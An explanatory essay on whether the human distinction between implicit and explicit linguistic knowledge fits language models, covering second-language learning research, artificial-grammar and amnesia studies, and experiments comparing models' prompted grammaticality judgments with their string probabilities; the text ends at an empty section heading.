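# Where the comparison with human implicit and explicit knowledge fails for language models

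## What is being compared when models are said to have implicit and explicit knowledge?

Implicit linguistic knowledge is what a person shows in using a language, whether or not they can state it. Explicit linguistic knowledge is knowledge about a language that a person can state or apply deliberately, such as a grammar rule from a textbook. Linguists and psychologists drew this distinction for people, and it matters most in the study of second-language learning. Researchers who test language models (computer programs that learn to predict text) have since borrowed both terms because the models show what looks like a similar split. When asked whether a sentence is good, a model often gives an answer that disagrees with the probability it assigns to the sentence.

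After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are" rather than "is", because the verb has to agree with "keys" even though the singular "cabinet" is closer to the verb.

Native speakers of English say "are" and rarely notice that there was a choice, and many would struggle to state the rule. *Dancing with Deer* (Bonial, Bonn and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025), a chapter on idioms and other multiword expressions, uses a similar sentence about a house key. Speakers make the verb agree with "key" across a long relative clause, yet most could not draw the sentence's parse tree (a diagram of its grammatical structure) without training.

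A classroom learner may be in the opposite position, able to recite the rule but still liable to break it in conversation. Ellis (2005), in *Measuring Implicit and Explicit Knowledge of a Second Language*, lists the third-person -s (with the typical error "Hiroshi live with his friend Koji") as a structure that courses introduce early and learners acquire late. Sato and Felser (2010), in *Sensitivity to Morphosyntactic Violations in English as a Second Language*, tested proficient learners whose first languages were German, Japanese and Chinese. The learners showed excellent knowledge of agreement when they completed sentences with no time limit, but they differed from native speakers when they had to judge sentences at speed. Chinese has no subject–verb agreement, and Wang, Gabriele and Fiorentino (2025), in *Examining sensitivity to subject-verb agreement in a second language (L2)*, start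 from a hypothesis under which agreement should be particularly difficult for Chinese speakers, especially in tasks that leave little room for knowledge about rules.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023), the source of the cabinet example, compares two ways of testing a language model. A researcher can feed the model the five words and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Or the researcher can put the five words inside a question, "What word is most likely to come next?", and compare the same two probabilities after the question. A model that did the second task perfectly would give identical probabilities both times, but in Hu and Levy's experiments the two methods often gave different results.

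### Implicit and explicit knowledge in people

Ellis separates the two kinds of knowledge by seven contrasts, which he drew up for second-language learners.

| | Implicit knowledge | Explicit knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | An intuition of what is right | Conscious awareness of the norm |
| Type | Procedural (knowing how) | Declarative (knowing that) |
| Systematicity | Variable but systematic | Patchy and inconsistent |
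| Access | Automatic | Controlled |
| Typical use | Fluent performance | Moments of difficulty in planning |
| Self-report | The speaker cannot verbalise it | The speaker can verbalise it |
| Learnability | Possibly only within a critical period | At any age |

Ellis calls the last contrast contentious. He also warns against equating explicit knowledge with skill at reciting rules, since a learner can know a rule consciously but lack the vocabulary to explain it. Conscious awareness and a critical period have no agreed counterpart in a language model, so anyone who applies the distinction to models relies on the other contrasts, mainly the type of knowledge, its typical use and self-report.

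"Metalinguistic" means "about language itself". A metalinguistic question asks about a sentence instead of using it, such as whether "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is acceptable, and a metalinguistic judgment is the answer. In the human literature, such a judgment can draw on implicit or explicit knowledge, depending on how the person goes about answering. Ellis takes from the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith a distinction between recognising at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, which she calls epilinguistic, and knowing why it is, for which she reserves "metalinguistic". A child can recognise the error well before knowing the reason for it. Ellis relies on a similar idea in his own tests, using a timed grammaticality judgment test to measure implicit knowledge and an untimed test with the same content to measure explicit knowledge.

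### Two ways of measuring a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, usually written P(token | context). To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The probability of a whole sentence follows from the chain rule. For a sentence of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ:

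P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The product is tiny for all but the shortest sentences, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. This sum is the logarithm of the sentence's string probability.

A single string probability says little about grammar. Every extra token multiplies in another factor below one, and rare words pull the product down further, so a faultless sentence about an ormolu escritoire may well be less probable than "The keys is here". Researchers therefore use minimal pairs: two sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one acceptable and the other not. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat probability and grammaticality as distinct notions and give a theoretical account of why comparison within such pairs can still be informative. The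 usual measure is the one that Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compute:

Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

Let S₁ be "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and S₂ the same sentence with "is". The two sentences are identical up to the verb, so the terms for those tokens cancel. This leaves the difference at the verb and any difference in how probable "on the table" is after each verb. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the model gives "are" a probability of 0.12 and "is" 0.03, and that the ending is equally probable in both. Then Δ is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. A positive Δ means that the model favours "are", and its size shows how strongly. This is direct measurement because the researcher compares the model's probabilities without asking it anything.

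A prompted judgment is the model's answer to a question about a sentence or a pair of sentences. A forced-choice prompt shows both sentences in the pair and asks which is better, while a yes/no prompt asks about one sentence at a time. Researchers in these studies usually compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or of "1" and "2", as the next token after the question, instead of having the model write out an answer. A judgment–probability gap is any disagreement between these judgments and the string probabilities of the same sentences.

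Both measurements depend on how developers made the model. In pretraining, a procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting missing or upcoming tokens across a very large body of text. A base model has had only this training. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with suitable replies, and many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred replies. The three OpenAI models Hu and Levy tested illustrate these stages: one was essentially a plain text predictor, another also had supervised fine-tuning, and the third had reinforcement learning as well.

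I doubt that we can compare pretraining to growing up with a language and instruction tuning to going to school, because instruction tuning mostly trains a model to respond to requests, and grammar lessons are at best a small part of it. Models also don't need instruction tuning to do better than chance on metalinguistic prompts. All 21 models that Song and colleagues tested did so, including several base models.

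### Who draws the comparison, and how firmly

The comparison assigns one measurement to each kind of knowledge. String probability stands for implicit knowledge, and prompted judgment stands for explicit knowledge.

Song and colleagues draw the comparison cautiously, putting both "explicit" and "implicit" in quotation marks. They conclude that a model's "explicit" metalinguistic knowledge is dissociated from the "implicit" generalisations behind the strings it generates. (Two performances are dissociated when they vary independently, which researchers take as evidence that they rest on different knowledge or processes.) Their evidence is that a model's answers predicted its own string probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

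Other papers use these terms without scare quotes. *LingGym* (2025) describes earlier work as measuring models' implicit linguistic knowledge through token scores, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) and probes. Probes are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activations. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) presents its benchmark, which covers more than 2,600 languages, as an assessment of "explicit linguistic knowledge". Bonial and colleagues write of tacit and meta-linguistic knowledge, and state outright that the distinction applies to language models as it does to speakers.

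These works use similar terms but often apply them to different things. The benchmark draws its material from a database of the structural features of languages, so its "explicit" knowledge includes facts about languages that few people speak, which is very different from a judgment about one English sentence. Song and colleagues use prompts only for the metalinguistic side of their comparison, but Bonial and colleagues use them to test tacit knowledge. They invented idioms, defined them in a prompt and asked a model to interpret new sentences that contained them. This task counts as a test of tacit knowledge because it concerns what a sentence means and requires no grammatical analysis. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) looks for grammatical knowledge in a model's hidden states, the internal activations from which it computes its probabilities, instead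 of in the probabilities themselves.

Hu and Levy make a related proposal using an older distinction from linguistics. Since Noam Chomsky, linguists have separated competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion, when tiredness or limited memory may interfere. Hu and Levy suggest that if the distinction applies to language models at all, string probabilities correspond to competence and responses to prompts correspond to performance. A model that fails a metalinguistic question may still have the relevant information in its probabilities but be unable to use it in answering.

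They also report an objection from the linguist Roni Katzir, who holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. He argues that a person who stumbles over a sentence can recover with more time, whereas extra time and resources don't help a model. The claim about extra time and resources now looks weak because, as Hu and Levy already noted, a model's errors can disappear when the prompt includes worked examples or when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The claim that behaviour directly reflects competence is harder to dismiss, because a model computes its answer to a prompt the same way it computes any other continuation.

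### The native speaker and the taught learner

People who compare models with humans may have either of two humans in mind, and the two lead to different expectations.

A native speaker's judgment about a sentence draws on implicit knowledge. Linguists ask people whether a sentence is acceptable because, on the standard view described by Song and colleagues, the answers can reveal implicit knowledge of linguistic rules. The speaker consults a feeling about the sentence and reports it. If models worked this way, their prompted judgments should follow their string probabilities, apart from slips, and a large gap between the two would need explaining. Hu and Levy's proposal fits this account most naturally, since it posits one body of knowledge and imperfect access to it. But on this account, calling the judgment "explicit knowledge" is misleading, because it draws on implicit knowledge and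 only the question is explicit.

A taught learner acquires explicit knowledge separately, from lessons and books, so we should expect gaps where that knowledge is wrong and the learner's speech is right, or the reverse. Researchers disagree about how separate the two kinds of knowledge are, and Ellis sets out several positions. The noninterface position holds that they involve different learning mechanisms and different parts of the brain. The strong interface position holds that practice can turn a taught rule into implicit knowledge. Weaker positions hold that this happens only under certain conditions, such as when the learner is developmentally ready for the structure.

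In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) explains what the taught-learner version would mean for a model. If the knowledge behind the model's judgments is factual, like knowing a bread recipe or a chess opening, then even a perfect score on prompted judgments would reveal little about its linguistic competence.

Pasternak leaves room for another reading. In direct measurement, the sentence is something the model might produce, while in a prompt it is part of the input. The two methods therefore differ not only in whether they test implicit or explicit knowledge but also in whether the sentence is output or input, and the second difference alone could explain a gap between their results. He compares this loosely to production and comprehension in people, and admits that the terms are anthropomorphic. If he is right, both measurements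 capture something central to how a model uses language, and neither human version of the comparison quite fits.

### Three places where the comparison may fail

The same parameters produce both measurements, the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and the probability of "Yes" after a question about the sentence. In pretraining, the model also learns from grammar books and ordinary prose by the same procedure, which makes it harder to compare with a learner who picks up implicit knowledge in conversation and explicit knowledge in class.

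Models may also lack a separate metalinguistic faculty. On Ellis's account of Karmiloff-Smith's work, children become able to explain what is wrong with a sentence at about five years or later, after they can already recognise the error. A model that answers "No" to a question about a sentence might be using only its general ability to answer questions. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* points out that prompting relies on the assumption that the model follows the instruction faithfully and understands what grammaticality means.

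Finally, a model's answers depend on the format of the question. Pasternak tested whether models can tell where the stress belongs in a sentence, as in the difference between "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" and "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY". When he marked the stressed word with random symbols, the larger models did well above chance on forced-choice prompts, but yes/no answers about the same sentences were around chance. He allows that better wording might improve the yes/no results. People also give more informative judgments when they see both sentences together, so the effect of format counts against the comparison only if it differs in kind or degree between models and people.

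## What shows that people have two kinds of linguistic knowledge?

People's use of a language doesn't always match what they can say about its rules. In 1992 Green and Hecht asked 300 German learners of English to correct faulty sentences and state the rule each one broke. According to Ellis, the learners corrected 78% of the sentences but gave the right rule for only 46%. Macrory and Stone (2000) found the opposite pattern in British secondary-school pupils learning French. The pupils knew that the perfect tense needs an auxiliary verb and usually supplied one in gap-filling exercises, but in free speech and writing they typically left it out, except in set phrases with "j'ai".

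One kind of knowledge could explain both findings. The German learners may have lacked only the words to state the rules, as Ellis points out. The pupils learning French may have been too focused on what they wanted to say to apply a rule they knew. To get stronger evidence, researchers need to control what people learn and test it in more than one way.

### Reber's letter strings

Arthur Reber's 1967 experiments provided that control. *Implicit Learning*, a fifty-year retrospective by Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues, credits his paper with introducing the term "implicit learning" and describes his method as a laboratory stand-in for learning a language.

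Reber made strings of letters using a finite-state grammar, a network of points connected by one-way arrows, each carrying a letter. Following the arrows from the start to an exit spells out a grammatical string. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) gives an example of such a grammar, which produces strings such as MVT, MTTV and MTTTVT. Any number of Ts can come between the M and the V because one T arrow leads back to the point where it starts.

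Some of Reber's subjects memorised strings from the grammar, while others memorised random strings. Those who had learned the grammatical strings then saw 44 test strings and had to accept the new ones that fitted the rules and reject the rest. They got 79% right, well above chance, yet they could not report the rules. Reber concluded that they had learned the rules unconsciously, which resembles a native speaker's command of agreement.

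This conclusion combines the claim that the subjects learned without awareness with the claim that they learned abstract rules. Shanks and St. John doubt both claims, and they treat them separately because either could be true without the other.

### Did the subjects learn rules or letter pairs?

Shanks and St. John set two conditions that an experiment must meet before anyone can call its subjects unaware. One of these, the Information Criterion, requires the experimenter to ask about the knowledge that actually produced the performance. They give the example of experiments from the 1950s in which subjects said whatever words they liked and the experimenter murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. The subjects produced more plurals but could not report the connection. Dulany (1961) showed that they had been acting on the idea that the experimenter approved when they stayed within one category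 of meaning. A subject who has just said "emeralds" and stays with gemstones will probably say "rubies", which is also plural. The subjects were aware of the idea they were acting on, but the experimenters had asked them about the connection with plurals.

The Sensitivity Criterion requires a test of awareness to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. An open-ended request to explain the rules is a poor test by this standard, because people generally recognise much more than they can recall unaided.

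Later experiments suggest that Reber's study failed on both counts. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, trained subjects on a grammar that Reber had also used, then asked them to recognise pairs of letters rather than state rules. The subjects did well, and pairs that had occurred more often in training seemed more familiar to them (a correlation of 0.61). Perruchet and Pacteau also tested two kinds of ungrammatical string. On a scale where zero means guessing, subjects scored 22 when a string contained a forbidden pair, but only 7 when all its pairs were legal and in the wrong order. Someone who had worked out the network should have detected both kinds. Conscious knowledge of letter pairs, with some knowledge of which pairs can begin or end a string, was enough to explain how well the subjects did.

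Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, reached a similar result with a different test. They showed subjects the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. The answers accounted for how the subjects classified whole strings and revealed more knowledge than their free reports did.

Reber and his colleagues reply that unconscious knowledge may influence such tests, so that a subject picks the right continuation without knowing why. Shanks and St. John answer that if recognition and completion do not count as tests of awareness, only verbal report is left, and verbal report can never meet the Sensitivity Criterion. In a commentary printed with Shanks and St. John's article, Baeyens, De Houwer and Eelen object that the distinction between aware and unaware knowledge loses its meaning if any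 behaviour that might reflect a belief counts as awareness of it.

Perruchet and colleagues (1992), in *A reinterpretation of some earlier evidence for abstractiveness of implicitly acquired knowledge*, attribute part of the disagreement to this choice of test. Researchers who believe in inaccessible knowledge tend to use tests resembling recall, and their critics use tests resembling recognition. Paul Reber (2013) reports that, because there is no agreed measure of consciousness, some authors would drop the term "implicit memory", while others would define the kinds of memory by their other characteristics. The second approach suits linguistic knowledge better, because the relevant question is whether speakers can state or deliberately apply what they know, and experimenters can test that without a theory of consciousness.

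The evidence that people learn abstract rules is weak but not negligible. Reber and Lewis (1977) had subjects rearrange letters into grammatical strings, and found that the frequencies of letter pairs in the answers matched the full grammar better than they matched the training strings. This suggested that the subjects had learned something beyond the examples. Perruchet and colleagues showed that the result follows from the design. The training strings and the correct answers together made up the whole grammar, so any pair that was rare in training had to be common in the answers. They got the same pattern from people who had seen only isolated letter pairs.

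Transfer experiments provide stronger evidence. Altmann and colleagues had subjects study letter strings and then judge sequences of tones that followed the same grammar, with a tone in place of each letter. Remembering letter pairs doesn't help with tones, yet the subjects classified about 5% more sequences correctly than they would have without studying the letters. Shanks and St. John accept that some abstraction took place, but suspect that what the subjects learned was simple enough for them to report, for example that the first two symbols can't be the same.

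English agreement requires more than knowing which neighbouring words go together. A person who knew only that would tend to choose "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Learning adjacent pairs explains much of people's success with letter strings, but it would produce errors in ordinary sentences. A finding that people learn letter pairs consciously is therefore weak evidence about how they learned agreement.

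### Classification without recollection

Studies of patients with amnesia can avoid the dispute over verbal reports. Brain damage has impaired these patients' declarative memory, the memory for facts and events that a person can bring to mind, but has apparently left other kinds of learning intact. Knowlton and Squire (1996) explain that if patients trained on an artificial grammar classify new strings as well as other people do, then conscious memory of the training strings plays no material part in the judgments.

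Knowlton, Ramus and Squire (1992), in *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia*, tested 13 patients with amnesia and 14 control subjects. Both groups studied strings from a grammar and then classified new ones. The patients classified as well as the controls but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. If this were only because the recognition test was harder, the controls should have found it harder too. Shanks and St. John accept this point and agree that the patients have a real problem with one class of memory.

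They deny that it shows unconscious learning. A patient may have noticed, while studying, that every string began with M or V, and later forgotten having studied anything. This is a fair reply to Arthur Reber, whose claim was about awareness during learning. It is a weaker objection to the distinction between implicit and explicit linguistic knowledge, which concerns what people can do with their knowledge when they use it.

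In *Is implicit learning spared in amnesia?*, Channon and colleagues (2002) question the finding that amnesia spares implicit learning. They used a grammar in which a letter in one position determines the letter in another, so they could vary whether a string followed the rule separately from how familiar its letter pairs were. Neither patients with amnesia nor controls learned the rule. Both groups tended to accept strings made of familiar pairs, but the patients did so significantly less. Their learning was weaker than normal, and an easier test could have missed the difference.

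Evidence from other disorders is mixed. Schizophrenia impairs explicit memory, but *Intact Implicit Learning in Schizophrenia* reports that artificial-grammar learning survives, based on 48 patients and 24 healthy comparison subjects. In *Dissociations Within Nondeclarative Memory in Huntington's Disease*, Knowlton, Swerdlow and colleagues (1996) gave patients with Huntington's disease the grammar task and a second task that amnesic patients also perform normally. Huntington's disease impaired performance on only one of the two tasks. Amnesia therefore probably leaves several distinct abilities intact, and "implicit" may be a label for all learning that does not need declarative memory.

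### Could one memory do both jobs?

A dissociation between two tests does not by itself prove that people have two stores of knowledge, because a single store could produce the same result. Suppose a patient has only one memory, which contains a trace of every string studied. To classify a new string, the patient only needs to know whether it broadly resembles those traces. Recognition is harder because the patient must distinguish the studied strings from others that look very similar. If all the traces blur a little, fine distinctions are lost first, so recognition suffers while classification holds up. The patient then seems to have lost one kind of memory and kept another.

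Kinder and Shanks built this idea into computer simulations of memory in 2001 and reproduced results from amnesia without separate learning systems. Healthy people also resemble the patients when they have very little time to study the strings, because their recognition falls further than their classification. Ritchie (2006), in *Amnesia, Memory, and the Implicit/Explicit Learning Distinction*, notes that Shanks and his colleagues have in effect made two arguments about amnesia, first that it is irrelevant to the debate and then that a single system can simulate it. The second argument is more serious because it accepts the patients' results and explains them.

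A simulation shows that one memory could produce the pattern, but not that one does. The word "system" is also ambiguous. *Single Versus Multiple Systems* points out that the whole brain counts as one system at one level of description, so researchers have to say what would make two systems separate before looking for them. Shanks and St. John replace the divide between conscious and unconscious learning with one between slow, effortful hypothesis testing and fast memorisation of examples and fragments, both of which they regard as conscious. On their account, a taught grammar rule should still behave differently from a pattern absorbed by exposure.

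### Ellis's five tests

Letter strings have no meaning, and people study them for only minutes. Ellis studied learners of a real language to see whether different tests of the same grammar would fall into two groups. He tested 91 learners of English and 20 native speakers. The learners had studied English for ten years on average but had spent only 1.9 years in an English-speaking country. All five tests drew on the same 17 structures, although the oral story required only some of them.

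In the imitation test, people heard a statement, said whether they agreed with it, and then repeated it in correct English. Half the statements contained an error, which people had to correct while attending to the meaning, without being told where it was. In the narrative test, they read a story twice and retold it aloud within three minutes. In the timed judgment test, they saw 68 written sentences, each for 20% longer than native speakers had needed on average, or between 1.8 and 6.24 seconds. The untimed test used the same sentences with no time limit. In the metalinguistic knowledge test, people chose the rule that best explained each of 17 errors and identified parts of speech and other grammatical features.

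Ellis predicted that the first three tests would draw mainly on implicit knowledge and the last two on explicit knowledge. To check, he used a principal component factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that could account for the correlations among many scores. A test's loading on a factor is much like its correlation with that factor. The table gives the average scores, and the loadings for the learners.

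| Test | Native speakers | Learners | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 94% | 51% | 0.824 | 0.270 |
| Oral narrative | 99% | 72% | 0.805 | 0.065 |
| Timed judgments | 80% | 54% | 0.721 | 0.357 |
| Untimed judgments | 96% | 82% | 0.522 | 0.730 |
| Metalinguistic knowledge | 57% | 53% | 0.103 | 0.929 |

The tests divide as Ellis predicted, although untimed judgments load on both factors. The native speakers did much better than the learners on the tests where implicit knowledge should matter most, but only slightly better at explaining errors and naming grammatical categories. The learners' own reports also fit this division. In the untimed test, they said whether they had judged each sentence by rule or by feel. Those who reported using rules more often did better on the metalinguistic test (a correlation of 0.37) but no better at imitation or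 narration.

The evidence for a second factor is weaker than it looks in the table. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the total variation it explains, where 1 equals the variation of a single test. The first factor had an eigenvalue of 2.909 and the second 0.822, so the second explained less variation than a single test contributes. A common rule of thumb is to drop such factors, which would have left only one, perhaps general proficiency in English. Ellis kept the second because he had designed the tests to measure two things and because it explained another 16.4% of the variance. All five tests also correlated positively with one another, as they would if they all drew on one ability.

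Ellis then found that, in the untimed test, scores on correct sentences correlated with imitation scores, while scores on faulty sentences correlated with metalinguistic knowledge. When he reran the analysis using only the faulty sentences from that test, the two groups of tests separated more cleanly and the second eigenvalue rose to 0.982. This refinement is plausible, since people may accept a good sentence by feel but search for a reason before rejecting a bad one. However, Ellis adopted it after seeing the results. Ebadi, Abedalaziz and Saad, in *Measuring Explicit and Implicit Knowledge*, repeated four of the five tests with other learners, and untimed judgments again grouped with metalinguistic knowledge.

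Some predictions failed. Ellis expected learners to be more certain of judgments made by feel, but certainty was associated with using rules on 55 of the 68 sentences. There was also no clear evidence that implicit knowledge is more consistent than explicit knowledge. And the timed test may have measured something besides knowledge. Native speakers' scores fell from 96% to 80% under time pressure, though under any theory they had the implicit knowledge they needed. Ellis suggests that the time pressure may have led some learners to respond at random.

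### Fast rules

Time pressure separates implicit from explicit knowledge only if explicit knowledge is slow. According to Ellis, DeKeyser holds that practice can make a taught rule so automatic that it functions like implicit knowledge. Hulstijn thinks practice only helps learners apply the rule faster, and that the two kinds of knowledge remain fundamentally different. On either view, a well-practised learner might apply the third-person -s rule within two or three seconds. A good score on timed judgments would then be evidence of fast explicit knowledge.

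Suzuki and DeKeyser investigated this possibility in *Comparing Elicited Imitation and Word Monitoring as Measures of Implicit Knowledge* (2015). In word monitoring, people listen to sentences for their meaning and press a button when they hear a particular word. If they respond more slowly when the word follows a grammatical error, they have registered the error without being asked to look for it. Among Chinese speakers who had learned Japanese, imitation scores correlated with metalinguistic knowledge but not with word monitoring. Of Ellis's tests, imitation had loaded most heavily on the implicit factor, so this result casts doubt on what that factor measures.

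Vafaee, Suzuki and Kachinske extended the argument to grammaticality judgments in *Validating Grammaticality Judgment Tests* (2017). They added word monitoring and self-paced reading, in which people reveal a sentence word by word and tend to slow down after an error. In their analysis, timed and untimed judgments both measured explicit knowledge and differed only in the level of it they measured. They argue that asking someone whether a sentence is grammatical directs attention to form, even under a time limit.

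Godfroid and colleagues (2015) had reached a conclusion closer to Ellis's by tracking people's eyes as they judged sentences. Time pressure stopped the learners from looking back over a sentence but made no such difference to native speakers. The learners apparently used the extra time to check sentences in a way native speakers did not need to. This supports a difference between controlled and automatic processing, but fast explicit knowledge would also be automatic, so the result doesn't show whether Ellis or his critics are right. Their debate concerns people who learned the language later in life. For native speakers, who mostly had no rule to practise, the uncertainty is about the judgment itself.

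### What is a native speaker's intuition?

A native speaker of English who reads "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" immediately feels that something is wrong. On one influential view, this feeling comes directly from linguistic competence, the same unconscious grammar that the speaker uses to produce and interpret sentences. Ellis cites Gregg, who works in Chomsky's tradition and identifies a learner's competence with what the learner knows intuitively, as opposed to what the learner can explain.

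In *Ignorance of Language* (2006), the philosopher Michael Devitt rejects this view, which he calls the "voice of competence" view. He argues that an intuition about a sentence is an ordinary judgment about the world, made with the same general reasoning that people apply to anything else. Competence provides only the data for this judgment, because the speaker can try the sentence out and notice how it strikes them. Devitt compares the speaker to a palaeontologist who glimpses a bit of white stone in a rock and thinks at once that it is a pig's jawbone. The judgment is quick, confident and hard to explain, but it comes from experience with fossils, not from a special mental faculty for identifying them.

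One of his arguments is that if a speaker's grammar produced judgments about sentences, it should also supply the reasons for them. If the grammar contains the rule that the verb agrees with "keys", it is puzzling that the speaker senses only that something is wrong and never becomes aware of the rule. His account also fits mistaken intuitions. Most people reject "The horse raced past the barn fell" on first reading, though it is grammatical and means "The horse that was raced past the barn fell". He can say that they notice they cannot make sense of it and wrongly conclude that it is ungrammatical. A defender of the older view can answer that the competence is sound and that the speaker's processing of the sentence broke down before the competence could produce a judgment.

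Devitt's view has more trouble explaining the judgments of untrained speakers. A palaeontologist has studied fossils, but people who have never thought about grammar still agree about many sentences they have never met. General reasoning could produce this agreement only if competence had already made the bad sentences feel bad. The two sides are then quite close, since both can accept that the feeling comes from implicit knowledge. They disagree over whether calling the sentence "ungrammatical" adds a step of interpretation. The results with learners suggest that it sometimes does, because rejecting a faulty sentence without time pressure was correlated with knowledge of rules, and small changes in the wording of the question can shift people's answers.

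If Devitt is right, even a native speaker's judgments are indirect evidence about implicit knowledge. A mismatch between judgments and use could then arise in the interpretation step, even if the speaker has only one body of knowledge about the rule.

### A checklist for a human dissociation

Evidence of four kinds bears on whether a person's implicit and explicit knowledge are distinct, and the human case meets the four requirements unevenly.

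1. **Separate learning histories.** Implicit knowledge should depend on early or extensive exposure, and explicit knowledge on teaching. In Ellis's data, learners who had started younger did better on timed judgments (a correlation of −0.23 with starting age), while those with more years of lessons did better at rejecting faulty sentences without a time limit (0.27). Both effects are small, and starting age had no reliable relation to imitation or narration. In 1995 DeKeyser taught some people the simple rules of an invented language and left others to infer them from examples. The taught group produced better sentences, but had up to 30 seconds for each, long enough to consult a rule.

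2. **Different effects of time pressure.** Haste should harm explicit knowledge more. Learners lost 28 percentage points between Ellis's untimed and timed tests, against 16 for native speakers. The difference is in the right direction, but practised rules can be fast, so a person who does well under pressure may still be using them.

3. **Selective damage.** Injury or illness should remove one kind of knowledge and spare the other. Amnesia comes closest to meeting this requirement, but the evidence concerns letter strings. It also runs in one direction only: the stronger case would include patients who recognise the strings they studied and yet cannot classify new ones, which is much harder to get from a single blurred memory.

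4. **Separate factors across tests.** Tests of implicit knowledge should vary together, and so should tests of explicit knowledge, with only a weak link between the two groups. Ellis found this pattern with a second factor of borderline strength. Later studies also found two groups, but moved timed judgments and imitation from the implicit side to the explicit one, so the evidence that there are two dimensions is firmer than the evidence about which tests measure which.

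## How do a model's judgments differ from its token probabilities?

Researchers have to infer whether a test given to people measures implicit or explicit knowledge, and Ellis and his critics classified the same tests differently. With a language model, researchers can compute the probability it assigns to a sentence, ask it about the same sentence and compare the two results exactly. When Hu and Levy did this in 2023, the models resembled native speakers who follow rules they cannot state, because their probabilities favoured the better sentence more reliably than their answers did. In many newer models the answers are more reliable than the probabilities, so researchers comparing models with people now have to account for both patterns.

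### The gap in 2023

Hu and Levy tested three sizes of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model, with 80 million, 780 million and 3 billion parameters, alongside three OpenAI models. They set four tasks, listed here from the most to the least like ordinary next-word prediction:

1. Predict the last word of a sentence. The material was 384 simple factual sentences, such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings", and 222 openings of news articles from March 2023, which were probably too recent to be in the training data.
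2. Choose the more plausible of two words. "The archer released the" should continue with "arrow" rather than "interview". There were 395 such pairs.
3. Judge one sentence at a time, in answer to a yes/no prompt. The sentences came from 735 minimal pairs covering agreement, reflexive pronouns and other parts of English syntax.
4. Choose the better sentence from each of the same pairs, in answer to a forced-choice prompt.

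For every task, they compared direct measurement with three prompts: a short question, an instruction to "a helpful writing assistant", and a prompt that put more words between the sentence and the model's answer.

Direct measurement was nearly always at least as accurate as the prompts. Among the exceptions, the smallest Flan-T5 predicted words best when given the instruction, and two of the OpenAI models did relatively well with one of the prompts when choosing between words. Models that scored above chance on the grammar prompts did better when they saw both sentences of a pair than when they judged one at a time.

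Accuracy alone doesn't show whether two methods agree, since a model could score 80% with each and make its mistakes on different sentences. Hu and Levy therefore also compared the strength of the model's preferences. Across the minimal pairs, they correlated Δ, the difference in log probability, with the corresponding difference between the model's answers. The correlation was high for some combinations of task and prompt, but it generally weakened as the task became less like next-word prediction and the prompt became less like a direct measurement.

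In one small experiment, unlike the others, prompting did better than direct measurement of string probabilities. Hu and Levy tested an OpenAI model on minimal pairs in Mandarin. Direct measurement chose the right sentence about 60% of the time, and each of the three forced-choice prompts did so about 80% of the time. They suggest that the model, which OpenAI had optimised for English, was poor at scoring a Chinese sentence with no context and benefited from the extra Chinese text in the prompt. If so, string probabilities could already understate what a model knew.

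### Size and training

The models of 2023 were small or old by later standards. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether the gap depends on how capable a model is. They used 13 open models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. All were base models, so differences in instruction tuning could not affect the results.

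The grammar test used minimal pairs to compare direct measurement with a forced-choice prompt. The gap between the two is the difference in their log odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for an accuracy p. In an invented example, a model that scores 80% directly and 60% when prompted has a gap of 1.39 − 0.41, or 0.98, and a larger model that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.81. Log odds are useful here because an improvement from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors, while one from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them.

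The gap narrowed as models grew, both for grammar (p = 0.046) and for predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005). The grammar result is fragile because the evidence that the gap narrows within a family comes from only two Gemma models and three Llama-2 models. The study included only one Mistral model, and in the Pythia and OLMo families the gap hardly changed with size and the prompted scores stayed close to chance. Hu and Frank suspect that Pythia behaved differently because its developers trained it on about a tenth as much text as the others. That can't explain OLMo, whose training data was comparable in size to Llama-2's.

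Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Scores from direct measurement of word prediction rose quickly and then levelled off, while the prompted scores rose more steadily, so the gap closed with training. A reasoning task showed a similar pattern. They did not run this test on grammar, because even the fully trained model did poorly on the grammar prompt. It is still unknown how the gap in grammar develops during training.

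They argue that prompts add task demands, which are difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested, and that weaker models handle these less well. If so, the gap should shrink towards zero as models improve, but there is no reason to expect prompts to give better results than token probabilities.

### Prompts pull ahead on ordinary grammar

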